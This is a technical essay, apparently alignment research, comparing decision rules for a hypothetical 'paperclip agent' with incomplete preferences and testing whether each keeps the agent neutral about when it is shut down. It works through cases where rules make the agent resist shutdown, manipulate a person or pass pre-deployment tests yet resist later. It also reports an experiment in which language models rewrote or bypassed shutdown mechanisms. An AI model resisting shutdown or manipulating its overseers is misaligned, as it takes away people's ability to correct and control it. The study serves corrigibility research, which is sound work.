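| Utility function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Between A and B, the largest regrets are 2 and 3, so the agent takes A. Between B and C, they are also 2 and 3, so it takes B. But between C and A, they are 1 and 4, so it takes C. An agent that considered one swap at a time could repeat this cycle indefinitely. Planning ahead would protect it, as it would protect an agent with unfilled gaps.

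### Hedging with a coin

The rule favors hedging more strongly than maximin does. If b = ±4 again and the agent chooses Allow with probability t and Resist otherwise, its regret is 2.6(1 − t) under b = −4 and 3.8t under b = +4. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at t = 0.41. The agent therefore allows shutdown 41% of the time, which reduces its largest regret from 2.6 to 1.54.

Doubling the b = −4 function raises t to 0.58. The choice of unit now affects how often the agent resists, but no unit stops it from resisting altogether, because whenever two functions disagree about two options, each option has positive regret under one of them, and the best mixture gives each option some chance. As the range of b widens symmetrically, t approaches one half, and at ±1,000 it is 0.4996. The agent then comes close to choosing at random between its maximal options, which is the behaviour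 the second criterion was supposed to improve on.

The agent may not follow the coin's result either. If the coin lands on Allow and the agent compares the two options again, it will switch to Resist, because Resist has the lower maximum regret.

An agent that can't randomise may find a lottery that reduces its largest regret. The Hedge option, which gives a 55% chance of a long life, has regrets of 1.9 and 2.1. Its largest regret is therefore 2.1, compared with 2.6 for Resist and 3.8 for Allow. The agent chooses Hedge, although neither utility function ranks it first.

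### Predicting whether the agent will resist

Under the Hurwicz rule, α and the utility set determine whether the agent ranks Allow above Resist. Under minimax regret, the ranking also depends on what else the agent can do, which makes tests before deployment harder to interpret. For example, an agent with b = −5 or +3 would pass every test that offered it only Allow and Resist, but would resist after deployment if it could also entrench itself.

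An option's regret is largest at one end of the range of b, so the menu affects the prediction only through the best available value at the lowest b and the best available value at the highest. Developers therefore don't need a full list of options. In the example with Entrench, the agent ranks Resist above Allow if some option is worth more than 4.9 under b = +3 and the best value under b = −5 stays at 0.7. To predict a regret agent's behaviour, developers would have to know its most attractive way to secure a long life, even if they were sure the agent would never choose that option. A capable agent may well find such options before its developers do.

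Stoye's main idea is to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures, through violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. An observer can use menu dependence in the same way to detect multiple utility functions. If the agent had only one utility function, a new option would raise the regret of all the old ones by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. So if an agent follows minimax regret and switches between Allow and Resist because of an option it doesn't take, it must be using more than one function. In the paperclip example under short-zero scaling, maximin and Hurwicz agents make the same choices as an agent with a single function, so an observer can't detect multiple functions this way.

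### Regret over uncertain rewards

Computer scientists mostly use the rule for a different problem, in which a person has one true reward function that is unknown to the machine. Regan and Boutilier studied Markov decision processes, the standard model of planning, in which actions move an agent between states with known probabilities and earn rewards. Their planner was given only an upper and lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It chose the policy whose largest regret, over all the reward functions within the bounds, was smallest. If that largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever of those reward functions is the true one.

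They also used the rule to choose what to ask a simulated user. The planner asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain reward was at least some amount, and concentrated on rewards that affected either its current policy or the policy that would cause it the most regret. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. In a server-management problem with 900 unknown rewards, regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, and the planner asked about 12% of the rewards. A planner that used maximin asked about 68% of them and found worse policies. Regan and Boutilier's follow-up, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, sped up the calculation by using policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function.

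Recent work has extended the method to rewards that machines learn from human feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that demonstrations or comparisons often leave a set of reward functions equally plausible. Most existing algorithms pick one arbitrarily, but Lazzati and Metelli minimise the worst loss over the set, and when the task is planning, that loss is regret. They treat the remaining loss as a measure of how uninformative the feedback was. If it is too large, the designer should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, so it doesn't test minimax regret planning.

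Exact planning has become faster. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) includes a machine-maintenance problem with 18 possible combinations of labour and material costs. On versions with 6, 51 and 501 states, the paper's algorithm found a single policy and proved it optimal in at most 9 seconds. An older exact method found equally good policies, but could not prove them optimal within five minutes in the two larger cases. The much simpler approach of planning for the average costs gave a largest regret only 4% to 9% above the minimum, and the best of the 18 policies designed for a single combination matched the minimum.

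The clearest comparison between regret and worst-case value comes from language models. Developers often train a model to score well on a reward model, which imitates human ratings. Too much of this training raises the score while the answers get worse. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to keep its largest regret low when the true rewards could differ from the learned ones by up to a set amount. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the results. The table gives each method's peak improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

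| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
| Regret, basic version | 1.17 |
| PPO (standard method) | 1.20 |
| GRPO (standard method) | 1.27 |
| Regret, refined version | 1.43 |

Both regret versions did far better than worst-case value, but the basic version did slightly worse than the standard methods, so the overall lead depends on the refinements. These spread the correction over several sampled answers and allow for more error as the model moves away from its starting point. All the scores come from a reward model, which may share some of the flaws of the one used in training.

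Wang and colleagues explain the gap between the regret and worst-case methods by how each uses the learned ranking. For a single prompt, the worst-case method penalises the model for concentrating on any one answer, whether the learned rewards rank it first or last. The regret method hedges mainly towards answers that might be best. They prove that if the learned rewards rank the answers correctly, the regret method's true reward is at least as high as the worst-case method's. As the possible error in the learned rewards grows, however, the ideal regret policy comes closer to choosing uniformly at random among all answers, much as the paperclip agent approaches an even coin toss.

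Menu dependence also matters in practice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn stakeholders' utilities and reuse them as the available transplant policies change. It does not minimise regret over a fixed set of policies, because a regret bound for one set does not generally hold for another, whereas a good estimate of the utilities remains useful.

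These successes give little support to using the rule for shutdown. The planning and language-model studies measure all the candidate rewards on one scale, which supplies the common unit. They also assume that one candidate is correct, so a small maximum regret limits how much the person can lose, and more feedback can rule out candidates. The paperclip agent's utility functions represent gaps in its preferences, and none of them is the true one. More information would not remove any of them, and removing them would bring back a preference about when the agent is shut down.

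## Levi's two-stage procedure

The philosopher Isaac Levi (1982) says in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* that an agent whose values or beliefs conflict has several "permissible" functions, that it may use any of them to evaluate its options, and that none of them is true or false. In the planning studies, by contrast, one of the candidate reward functions was correct and the planner did not know which.

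His argument concerns degrees of belief. Suppose Miss Julie, a tennis spectator, is torn between believing to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.1 that a certain player will win. If one of these were the true degree and she gave the first a probability of x, she could average them into a single degree of belief, 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), and would no longer be torn. The same holds for utilities. If the paperclip agent thought b = −4 and b = +4 equally likely to be its true bonus, it would average them to b = 0 and have no preference gaps left.

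Levi first published his procedure in 1974, in "On Indeterminate Probabilities", and developed it in the book *Hard Choices* (Levi 1986), where he argues that a rational choice must be admissible but need not be the best. The chapter *Value Structures* gives the example of Jones, who owes someone money. His duty to repay makes paying by cash or by cheque better than not paying, but doesn't settle how cash compares with a cheque. Rankings that put either first are therefore permissible.

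An option is admissible if it passes a series of tests in a fixed order:

1. **E-admissibility.** The option has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible function.
2. **P-admissibility.** If some available option would let the agent stay undecided between the E-admissible ones, the agent considers whether to take it.
3. **S-admissibility.** Among the options that remain, the agent keeps those with the highest security level, which is the value of the worst that could happen.

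Levi thinks that the middle test rarely matters for gambles and other practical decisions, and he usually leaves it out. That leaves two stages.

### Best under at least one function

Allow and Resist both pass the first stage, because Allow is best when b = −4 and Resist is best when b = +4. This stage needs no common scale, because rescaling a function never changes which option it ranks first. Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) includes all such rescaled versions in the agent's set of functions, along with every average of the functions in it.

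With only two options, the E-admissible options are usually just the maximal ones, but with three or more, an option can be maximal without being best under any function. Levi (1999) illustrates this in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* with two gambles and the option of refusing both. The person has no view about the probability of H₁.

| Option | If H₁ is true | If H₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
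| First gamble | $55 | −$45 |
| Second gamble | −$45 | $55 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

If H₁ has probability x, the gambles are worth 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x. At least one of these is always $5 or more, so refusing is never best. But neither gamble beats refusing at every value of x, so refusing is still maximal. If every payoff from the gambles were $10 lower, both would be worth −$5 at x = 0.5, and refusing would be E-admissible too.

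Levi uses the pair of cases to criticise the view, defended by Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley, that an agent may choose any maximal option. Maximality treats the two cases alike because it depends only on how the options compare in pairs, not on how large the differences are. It also lets the agent choose an option that no permissible function ranks highest, which Levi compares to believing a proposition one has already ruled out. Levi himself allowed maximality in some special cases in 1980, but withdrew this after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

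Walley answers that the two tests agree once the agent can choose any random mixture of its options. A coin toss between the two gambles is worth $5 whatever the value of x, so it rules out refusing. Levi replies that agents rarely have every mixture available, and that if they always did, nobody could ever face a choice between just two things. In 2003, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, showed that the tests can disagree even when all mixtures are available, if the set of probabilities leaves out its boundary. Bonuses can produce a similar disagreement. Suppose one option is best only at b = 2, and the set contains every b above 2 but not 2 itself. If each rival overtakes it only some distance above 2, no single rival beats it under every function, so it stays maximal although no function in the set ranks it first.

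Levi's procedure contrasts more sharply with maximin. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who proposed maximin over a set of probabilities, would have the person refuse both gambles, and they consider this intuitively the best option in a similar case. Levi objects that she would never refuse both if she knew the true chance of H₁. This is a good argument about chances, but it does not carry over to utilities, because on Levi's own view the agent has no true utility function to discover. A different objection does carry over, which is that refusing both gambles is not best under any function the agent accepts.

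This matters for an agent that might resist shutdown, because the Hedge option fails Levi's first test. Hedge gives up a paperclip at each length to raise the chance of a long life to 55%, and it tempted both a maximin agent and a regret agent.

| Option | b = −4 | b = +4 | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.8 | 1.6 | b is below −0.75 |
| Hedge | −1.1 | 3.3 | never |
| Resist | −1.8 | 5.4 | b is above −0.75 |

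Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives a quick way to spot such compromises. Two politicians, George and Tony, have to agree on a war policy. George wants to stay the course and Tony wants to cut and run, and each ranks a phased withdrawal second. Set each man's favourite option to 1 and his least favourite to 0. If phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both, no average of their views puts it first, and Levi prohibits it. Hedge scores 0.27 under b = −4 and 0.45 under b = +4. (Levi says that an option fails only if both its scores are below 0.5, but one with scores of 0.4 and 0.55 fails too. The exact condition is that the scores add up to less than 1.)

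However, the first stage does not rule out resisting altogether. Resist is best under every b above −0.75, so an agent that used only this stage could choose it.

### What counts as the worst case

An option's security level depends on how we divide its possible consequences into cases. Levi illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When the prize is $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

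If we divide the consequences by the colour of the ball, every bet can lose, so all four have a security level of zero. We can instead divide them by the contents of the urn and value each bet at its average payoff for those contents. The bet on red then has a security level of $33, because it is worth that whatever the urn contains, and the bet on black has a security level of zero, because the urn may have no black balls. "Black or yellow" has a security level of $67 and "red or yellow" has $33. This second division fits what most people choose.

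Levi doesn't think rationality favours either division. In a footnote to the 1974 paper he suggested that one of them was correct, but in 1978 he withdrew this and said the choice depends on the agent's goals and values. He also came to treat the whole stage as optional. In the 1999 paper, he writes that he is "not urging that rational agents be obliged" to maximise security, and that they may use another secondary criterion. They must still choose an E-admissible option.

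Levi's account is least definite when several utility functions are permissible, which is the case that matters most for the paperclip agent. The simple version assumes a single assessment of security. Levi mentions a more general version with several permissible assessments, and his treatment of one indeterminate case shows how it would work. If some assessments favour one option and others favour another, both options are S-admissible. In a 1999 paper, he says "security level" is ambiguous between the worst possible outcome and the lowest expected utility, and adopts the second meaning "to fix ideas". Nothing in that paper depends on comparing utility functions, because the payoffs are in dollars and only the probabilities vary.

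### Worst outcome or lowest expectation

Whether the agent resists shutdown depends on how the ambiguity is resolved. One reading takes an option's security level to be its worst outcome under each utility function. With short-zero scaling, Allow can lead to a short life worth 1 or a long life worth 3 + b, so its security level is min(1, 3 + b). Resist has a security level of min(0, 2 + b), which is exactly 1 lower for every b. Long-zero scaling changes the levels but not the differences between them.

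| Scaling | Allow, b = −4 | Resist, b = −4 | Allow, b = +4 | Resist, b = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-zero | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long-zero | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 |

Allow is more secure under every function, so the agent allows shutdown. The probability of a long life doesn't affect the choice, because an outcome with a 10% chance counts as much as one with a 90% chance. The agent also chooses Leave over Seek, since those options lead to the same trajectories as Allow and Resist. A coin toss between Allow and Resist passes the first stage because it ties for best at b = −0.75, but it fails the second because it has the same worst outcomes as Resist.

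This reading avoids most of the problems of the earlier rules. It compares options only within each function, so it needs no common zero or unit when the functions agree about security. The agent can also have bonuses and penalties of any size, because Allow is ahead by one paperclip at every b. It can therefore satisfy POST in full, which it could not do under maximin, the Hurwicz rule or minimax regret.

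If security instead means the lowest expected utility across the functions, these advantages disappear. Allow and Resist both pass the first stage, so the second stage is just maximin, which chooses Allow under short-zero scaling and Resist under long-zero. Levi's set of utility functions also contains every rescaled version of each function, including versions with ever larger negative constants added, so the lowest expected utility of any option falls without limit. This reading therefore gives no answer until someone selects one version of each function.

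### Ties, good odds and discarded options

The worst-outcome reading also has weaknesses, one of which is that options can tie. Suppose Allow and Resist both give 1 paperclip in a short life, but in a long life Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. When b = +4, the worst outcome of both options is a short life with 1 paperclip. Resist is then among the most secure options under one function, so the agent is permitted to choose it, although Neutrality requires Allow.

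Levi's more sophisticated version breaks such ties lexicographically. If the worst cases are equally good, the agent compares the second worst, then the third worst, and so on. When b = +4, the second-worst outcomes are worth 7 for Allow and 6 for Resist, so the agent chooses Allow. If each option leads to one trajectory per length, this method always favours an option that is at least as good as the alternative at every length and better at some.

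A more serious weakness is that comparing worst outcomes also ignores the odds *within* each length. Suppose Allow gives a 90% chance of 2 paperclips and a 10% chance of none, whether the life is short or long, while Resist gives 1 paperclip for certain. The chance of a long life is still 10% under Allow and 90% under Resist. Allow averages 1.8 paperclips at each length and Resist only 1, so Neutrality requires Allow. But the worst outcome is no paperclips under Allow and 1 under Resist, so Resist is more secure under every function. The agent therefore resists shutdown, giving up 0.8 expected paperclips at each length. Comparing the next-worst outcomes doesn't help, since the worst outcomes already differ.

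We could repair this by following Levi's second way of dividing the urn, treating each trajectory length as one case and valuing it at the option's expected utility given that length. Allow's cases are then worth 1.8 and 1.8 + b, and Resist's are worth 1 and 1 + b, so Allow is more secure under every function. With ties broken as before, this version follows Neutrality whenever both options reach the second stage. Levi's theory permits this division but does not require it, so developers would have to build it in.

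Even then, the neutral option may not reach the second stage. Suppose every trajectory under Allow and Resist has five more paperclips than in the original example. Suppose also that the agent has a third option, Gamble. Gamble almost guarantees a short life with 6.5 paperclips but carries a 2% risk of a long life with none.

| Option | Short life | Long life | Expected utility, b = −4 and +4 | Worst outcome, b = −4 and +4 |
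|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 6 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 8 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 5.8 and 6.6 | 4 and 6 |
| Resist | 5 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 7 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 3.2 and 10.4 | 3 and 5 |
| Gamble | 6.5 paperclips, probability 0.98 | 0 paperclips, probability 0.02 | 6.29 and 6.45 | −4 and 4 |

Gamble is best at low values of b and Resist at high ones. Allow is not best under any function, so the first stage discards it. Resist is more secure than Gamble under every function, so the agent resists, although allowing shutdown would have given it one more paperclip at each length. Without Gamble, the agent would have chosen Allow. Widening the range of bonuses to include b = +10 doesn't remove the problem, because Gamble is more secure than Resist there, so both options pass the second stage and the agent may still resist.

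Maximality, the test that Levi criticised, does better here than his own. A first stage based on maximality would keep Allow, which has the best worst outcome of the three options.

Levi knew that his procedure could reverse a choice in this way. In the example with two gambles, a person who can choose only between the first gamble and refusing will refuse, because refusing is more secure. If the second gamble becomes available, refusing is no longer E-admissible, so she must gamble. Gärdenfors and Sahlin considered this a strong objection because it violates property α, a standard condition which requires that any option the agent may choose from a larger menu also be permitted in a smaller menu that contains it. Levi replied that the condition makes sense only if choosing an option means judging it best. On his account, refusing was never better than the gambles in expected utility, so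 adding the second gamble did not overturn a judgement that it was. This defence may be sound as an account of rationality, but it does not help a developer whose agent starts resisting shutdown when an option is added.

### Putting Neutrality first

Since the first stage can discard the neutral option, we might replace that stage with Neutrality itself. The agent would first discard any option that another available option beats under Neutrality. If several remained, it would choose among them by a second criterion, which could not bring back a discarded option. Long-zero maximin is a hard test for this variant because, used alone, it leads the agent to resist shutdown.

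A third option, C, gives an even chance of a short life with 2 paperclips or a long life with 1. Neutrality does not determine how C compares with the other two, because C is better than both if the life is short and worse than both if it is long.

| Option | b = −4 | b = +4 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 4.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Resist | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent chooses Allow over Resist, by Neutrality. It chooses Resist over C, because 1.4 is more than −0.5, and C over Allow, because −0.5 is more than −2.4. These three choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the options can reproduce them.

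The variant does satisfy Neutrality. When all three options are available, Allow eliminates Resist, and maximin then selects C. The agent never resists if it could have allowed shutdown and had more paperclips at every length. But it may resist in other cases. Suppose Allow gives 5 paperclips in a short life and 3 in a long one, while Resist gives none and 3.01, with the usual odds. Resist is better in the long case by a hundredth of a paperclip, so Neutrality no longer applies. The lowest values are 1.2 for Allow and 2.31 for Resist, so the agent resists and gives up five paperclips in the short case.

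### Pumping the cycle

Someone could exploit the cycle by charging the agent for swaps. Suppose the agent starts with Allow and pays a tenth of a paperclip, from a stock it already holds, for each swap. It swaps Allow for C, C for Resist, and Resist for Allow, which leaves it where it started but with 0.3 fewer paperclips. An agent with unfilled gaps might also accept a losing series of swaps, but it could equally well refuse one of them, whereas this agent's rule requires it to accept every swap.

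Looking ahead solves the problem if the agent knows which offers are coming. Levi says something similar in reply to Walley, who worried about a person who refuses each of the two gambles in turn and so misses a certain $10 from taking both. Levi answers that if she expects both choices she should consider them together. The paperclip agent could likewise treat the whole series of swaps as a single menu:

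- keep Allow
- stop at C, having paid 0.1
- stop at Resist, having paid 0.2
- return to Allow, having paid 0.3.

By Neutrality, the plan of keeping Allow eliminates the last two plans. Of the remaining plans, stopping at C has a lowest value of −0.6 and keeping Allow has a lowest value of −2.4, so the agent plans to swap once and stop at C. Once it has C, it will want to swap again, so it must stick to its plan in order to stop there.

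Reasoning backwards gives the same result here without requiring the agent to be resolute. The agent foresees that it would swap Resist for Allow at the last step. Accepting Resist would therefore leave it with Allow minus 0.3, whose lowest value is −2.7, so it keeps C.

These answers depend on knowing the offers in advance. Levi says that a person who does not expect a second choice has nothing to worry about, but a dishonest trader could pump such an agent by revealing one offer at a time. The agent would be better protected if it remembered the options it had given up and refused anything that Neutrality ranks below one of them. Once it had swapped Allow for C, it would refuse Resist, because Allow beats Resist at both lengths. Its choice between C and Resist would then depend on its history. An observer who offered it those two options would see it choose Resist on one day and C on another,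 and could explain the difference only by knowing what it had given up.

One could also deny that the cycle is a fault. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational agent facing ambiguous odds should aim for robust choices, and that which choices are robust depends on the other options. Such an agent can legitimately break the usual conditions of consistency between menus. Levi would add that choosing Resist over C doesn't show that the agent prefers Resist. Thornley can't use this second defence. He defines preferences by choices, so on his account the agent's preferences do form a cycle. Under either defence, the agent still loses the 0.3 paperclips.

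### Lexicographic utilities

Levi's procedure applies its tests lexicographically. The agent compares options by security only if expected utility leaves more than one option, and each test uses ordinary numbers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the utilities themselves lexicographic. In its proposal for the shutdown problem, obeying a shutdown instruction takes priority over every other task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying.

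They model shutdown as a game in which a machine learns a person's preferences and acts on them. They first assume that the person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that their utilities add up. A machine with such a utility function can't be both useful and reliably willing to shut down, unless the value of shutting down depends on what the person has asked for, so that she prefers the machine to stop when she says "shut down" and to carry on when she says "don't shut down".

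A sufficiently valuable task would outweigh even a large penalty for evading the instruction, so Benavoli and colleagues make the penalty infinitely larger than anything the task could be worth. They give up the Archimedean property, under which enough copies of a smaller quantity always exceed a larger one. Each option has a list of utilities instead of a single number, and the machine considers the task only if options tie on obedience.

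Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a developer's system prompt could have the same priority over a user's requests. Current language models don't reliably behave this way. They describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models rewrote or bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

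The proposal treats incompleteness differently from Thornley's. Benavoli and colleagues want machines to recognise gaps in the *person's* preferences, because people who have to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time and look irrational. For shutdown, they give the machine a definite preference for stopping over carrying on once the person has asked it to stop.

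In the paperclip example, suppose the agent ranks options first by the probability of obeying and then by expected paperclips. The person has asked for shutdown, and a long life counts as disobedience. The probability of disobedience is 0.1 under Allow and 0.9 under Resist, so the agent chooses Allow. But it would also give up every paperclip it could make to reduce the 0.1 to 0.09. Neutrality rules out that trade, although many developers might accept it.

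Now suppose the person has not yet decided whether to tell the agent to stop. There is a 90% chance that she will, but the agent can lower it to 10% by using a paperclip's worth of effort to distract her. It will obey whatever she says, so the two options tie on obedience and the agent chooses the one with more expected paperclips. The expected total is 1.2 if it leaves her alone and 1.8 if it distracts her, as with Allow and Resist, so it distracts her. Developers could also give priority to avoiding manipulation, but they would first have to define manipulation, and this is one of the complicated targets that Thornley hoped to avoid.

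An agent with infinite penalties still satisfies Independence. Mixing two options with the same lottery shrinks their differences in obedience and in paperclips by the same proportion, so it never reverses the agent's ranking of them, though it can reverse a neutral agent's choice.

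## Why a ranking that counts the odds of shutdown times is not neutral

Under each of maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret, the paperclip agent gave up paperclips to change the time of its shutdown. A different scale or weight would correct the choice in one example but make it wrong in another. All three rules fail because they can rank one option above another solely for changing the odds of a long life. Almost any rule that does this violates Neutrality.

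### A small enough price

Suppose an agent could resist shutdown without giving up any paperclips. This version of Resist, called Free Resist, gives a 10% chance of a short life with 1 paperclip and a 90% chance of a long life with 3. Allow leads to the same two trajectories and differs only in the odds, with a 90% chance of the short one.

Suppose an agent's decision rule makes it choose Free Resist over Allow every time. Now suppose we change Free Resist so that it yields a hundredth of a paperclip less, whether the agent's life is short or long. Allow is now better by that amount at each length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose Allow. If the reduction is too small to change the agent's choice, the agent violates Neutrality.

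The same argument works for any two lotteries p and q that give positive probability to the same lengths and are equally good at every length:

1. Suppose the rule strictly favours q over p.
2. Pick a cost so small that the rule still favours q after we subtract the cost from q at every length.
3. p is now better than the reduced q at every length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose p.
4. The agent chooses the reduced q, which violates Neutrality.

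So as long as step 2 is possible, a neutral agent can't strictly prefer one of two options that differ only in the odds. If its rule ranks every pair of lotteries that cover the same lengths, two such options must tie, and the ranking can depend only on what each option gives at each length. Conversely, a complete ranking satisfies Neutrality if it depends only on the value at each length and ranks an option higher whenever one of those values rises and none falls.

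Thornley assumes that an agent has preferences only between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and that it satisfies a natural condition on shifts of probability. He notes that moving probability between lengths that are already possible then can't make a lottery better or worse for the agent.

### Rules that escape

Step 2 assumes that small enough losses are possible. If paperclips came only whole, and the agent valued better odds at less than one paperclip, it would never give up a paperclip to get them. But a 1% chance of losing a paperclip is an average loss of a hundredth of a paperclip, so lotteries make small losses possible even if paperclips can't be divided.

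Step 2 also assumes continuity, meaning that a small enough loss never reverses a strict preference. The procedure that applies Neutrality before any other criterion violates this assumption. Suppose its second criterion is long-zero maximin. Neutrality does not separate Free Resist from Allow. The lowest value is 2.4 for Free Resist and −2.4 for Allow, so the agent chooses Free Resist. But if Free Resist loses the agent a millionth of a paperclip at each length, Neutrality eliminates it and the agent chooses Allow. The odds of a long life can break a tie in this procedure, but they can't outweigh a loss at every length, however small.

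Step 2 is always possible for an agent with an infinitely large penalty for disobedience, because no number of paperclips can reverse its preference for obeying. Such an agent therefore does not escape in this way, even though its utilities are discontinuous in the usual sense.

The result does not apply to some other rules, because they never favour an option for its odds. Levi's comparison of worst outcomes treats Allow and Free Resist as equal, since they can lead to the same trajectories. Unanimity leaves the two unranked if the utility set satisfies POST in full, but it then also leaves Allow and the costly Resist unranked, so it is still not neutral.

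### What each rule would pay

Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret are all continuous in the paperclip example. If an option loses a small amount at each length, its expected utility falls by that amount under every utility function, so each rule's scores change only slightly.

We can also work out how many paperclips an agent would give up to raise its chance of a long life. When there are two options, each rule ranks them as if a long life carried a single bonus b, on the scales used here. If a short life has S paperclips and a long one has L, then raising the chance of a long life by d is worth d × (L − S + b) paperclips. The agent will give up any smaller number, in both the short life and the long one, to get that increase. If the figure is negative, it will give up paperclips to lower the chance instead.

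The table gives the highest price for moving the chance of a long life between 10% and 90%, when short lives have 1 paperclip and the utility set has b = ±4. (We can add the same stock of paperclips to every trajectory so that the agent can afford these prices.)

| Rule | Acts as if b is | Long lives have 3 | Long lives have 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, short-zero | −4 | 1.6, for a shorter life | 0.8, for a shorter life |
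| Maximin, long-zero | +4 | 4.8, for a longer life | 5.6, for a longer life |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0 | 1.6, for a longer life | 2.4, for a longer life |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.75, short-zero | −2 | 0 | 0.8, for a longer life |
| Minimax regret, two options | 0 | 1.6, for a longer life | 2.4, for a longer life |

The Hurwicz agent with α = 0.75 gives up nothing when long lives have 3 paperclips, but it does give something up when they have 4. With more than two options, the figures for minimax regret would depend on the other options, but failing with two is enough to show that the rule isn't neutral.

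### A vote among completions

These rules run into trouble partly because they compare utilities across functions, so an agent might fill the gaps in its preferences using rankings alone. Caspar Hare proposed that an agent may choose any option that comes first in at least one completion of its preferences. Martin Peterson objected that this permits a series of swaps that ends in a certain loss. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) answers the objection by making the agent use every completion. The agent lists all the strict rankings that fit its preferences and holds a vote with each ranking as one ballot.

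Kaivanto's example has an option A, a slightly better version A+, and an option B that the agent can't rank against either. Three rankings fit these preferences. He scores the options with the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option below it in each ranking. A+ gets 5 points, B gets 3 and A gets 1.

Free Resist, Resist and Allow have the same structure. Free Resist is better than Resist under every utility function, because it gives one more paperclip at each length. Allow is unranked against both.

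| Ranking, best first | Free Resist | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Resist, Allow, Resist | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Allow, Free Resist, Resist | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Free Resist, Resist, Allow | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The agent therefore strictly prefers Free Resist to Allow, although the two differ only in the odds of each shutdown time, so the general result applies. If Free Resist instead yields 0.99 fewer paperclips at each length, it is still slightly better than Resist and still unranked against Allow. The ballots don't change, so the agent gives up those paperclips to choose Free Resist over Allow.

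Free Resist wins because the list also contains Resist, an inferior version of it. If we replace Resist with an inferior version of Allow that gives one fewer paperclip at each length, Allow wins by the same margin. If the list contains only Allow and Free Resist, they tie. Kaivanto does not let the agent break ties at random, since that could bring back the losing swaps, so the agent needs another rule to determine whether it resists shutdown.

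Kaivanto also argues that the vote gives the agent a better than even chance of picking the option that turns out to have the higher utility. He compares the problem to a puzzle in which you see one of two numbers and guess whether it is the larger. You will be right more than half the time if you guess that it is whenever it exceeds a third number drawn at random. Here A plays the role of the third number, so knowing that A+ beats A is some evidence that A+ beats B. This reasoning suits a person who will discover how much they like each option, but the paperclip agent has no true utility function to discover.

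### The nearest complete ranking

Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, look for the complete ranking that changes an agent's choices as little as possible. For each menu, they count the options that are maximal under either the original preferences or the complete ranking, but not both. The distance between the preferences and the ranking is the sum of these counts over all menus drawn from a finite list.

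Their main theorem shows that the nearest complete ranking is always a completion, so it keeps every original preference. It is also maximal, meaning that no other completion contains all its comparisons and more ties. A second theorem gives a way to find it. Each option in a completion gets a score of 2 raised to the number of options ranked no higher than it, including itself. The nearest ranking is the completion whose scores have the largest sum.

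For Allow, Free Resist and Resist, ranking Allow level with Free Resist and above Resist gives 8 + 8 + 2 = 18. Ranking Allow level with Resist and below Free Resist gives 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. The first ranking is nearer, so the agent is indifferent between Allow and Free Resist, which differ only in the odds, and it refuses to give up a whole paperclip to resist. But if Free Resist yields a hundredth of a paperclip less at each length, it still ties with Allow, so the agent may choose it.

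The agent does worse if it has more ways to resist. Suppose we add two versions of Resist that also give up a paperclip at each length but have an 85% or a 95% chance of a long life. With b = ±4, the utility functions disagree about how to rank the three versions that give up a paperclip, but they all put Free Resist above each of them. Allow is unranked against all four. The total is now 96 if Allow ranks below Free Resist and level with the other three, and only 88 if it ranks level with Free Resist. So the nearest ranking puts Free Resist strictly above Allow, even if Free Resist gives up half a paperclip at each length. As with Kaivanto's vote, adding inferior versions of an option to the list favors that option.

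Both methods give better results if the starting preferences already include the comparisons that Neutrality makes. A completion keeps every preference it starts with, and an option that ranks above another on every ballot also gets more Borda points. Nishimura and Ok work out a case close to the example, in which each option is described by two whole numbers from 1 to some maximum. One option ranks above another if it is at least as high on both numbers and higher on one. Only one complete ranking is nearest to this one, and it orders options by the sum of the two numbers. They interpret the numbers as the welfare of two people, which makes the result utilitarian. If the numbers are instead the paperclips in a short life and in a long one, the nearest ranking ignores the odds, as Neutrality+ does.

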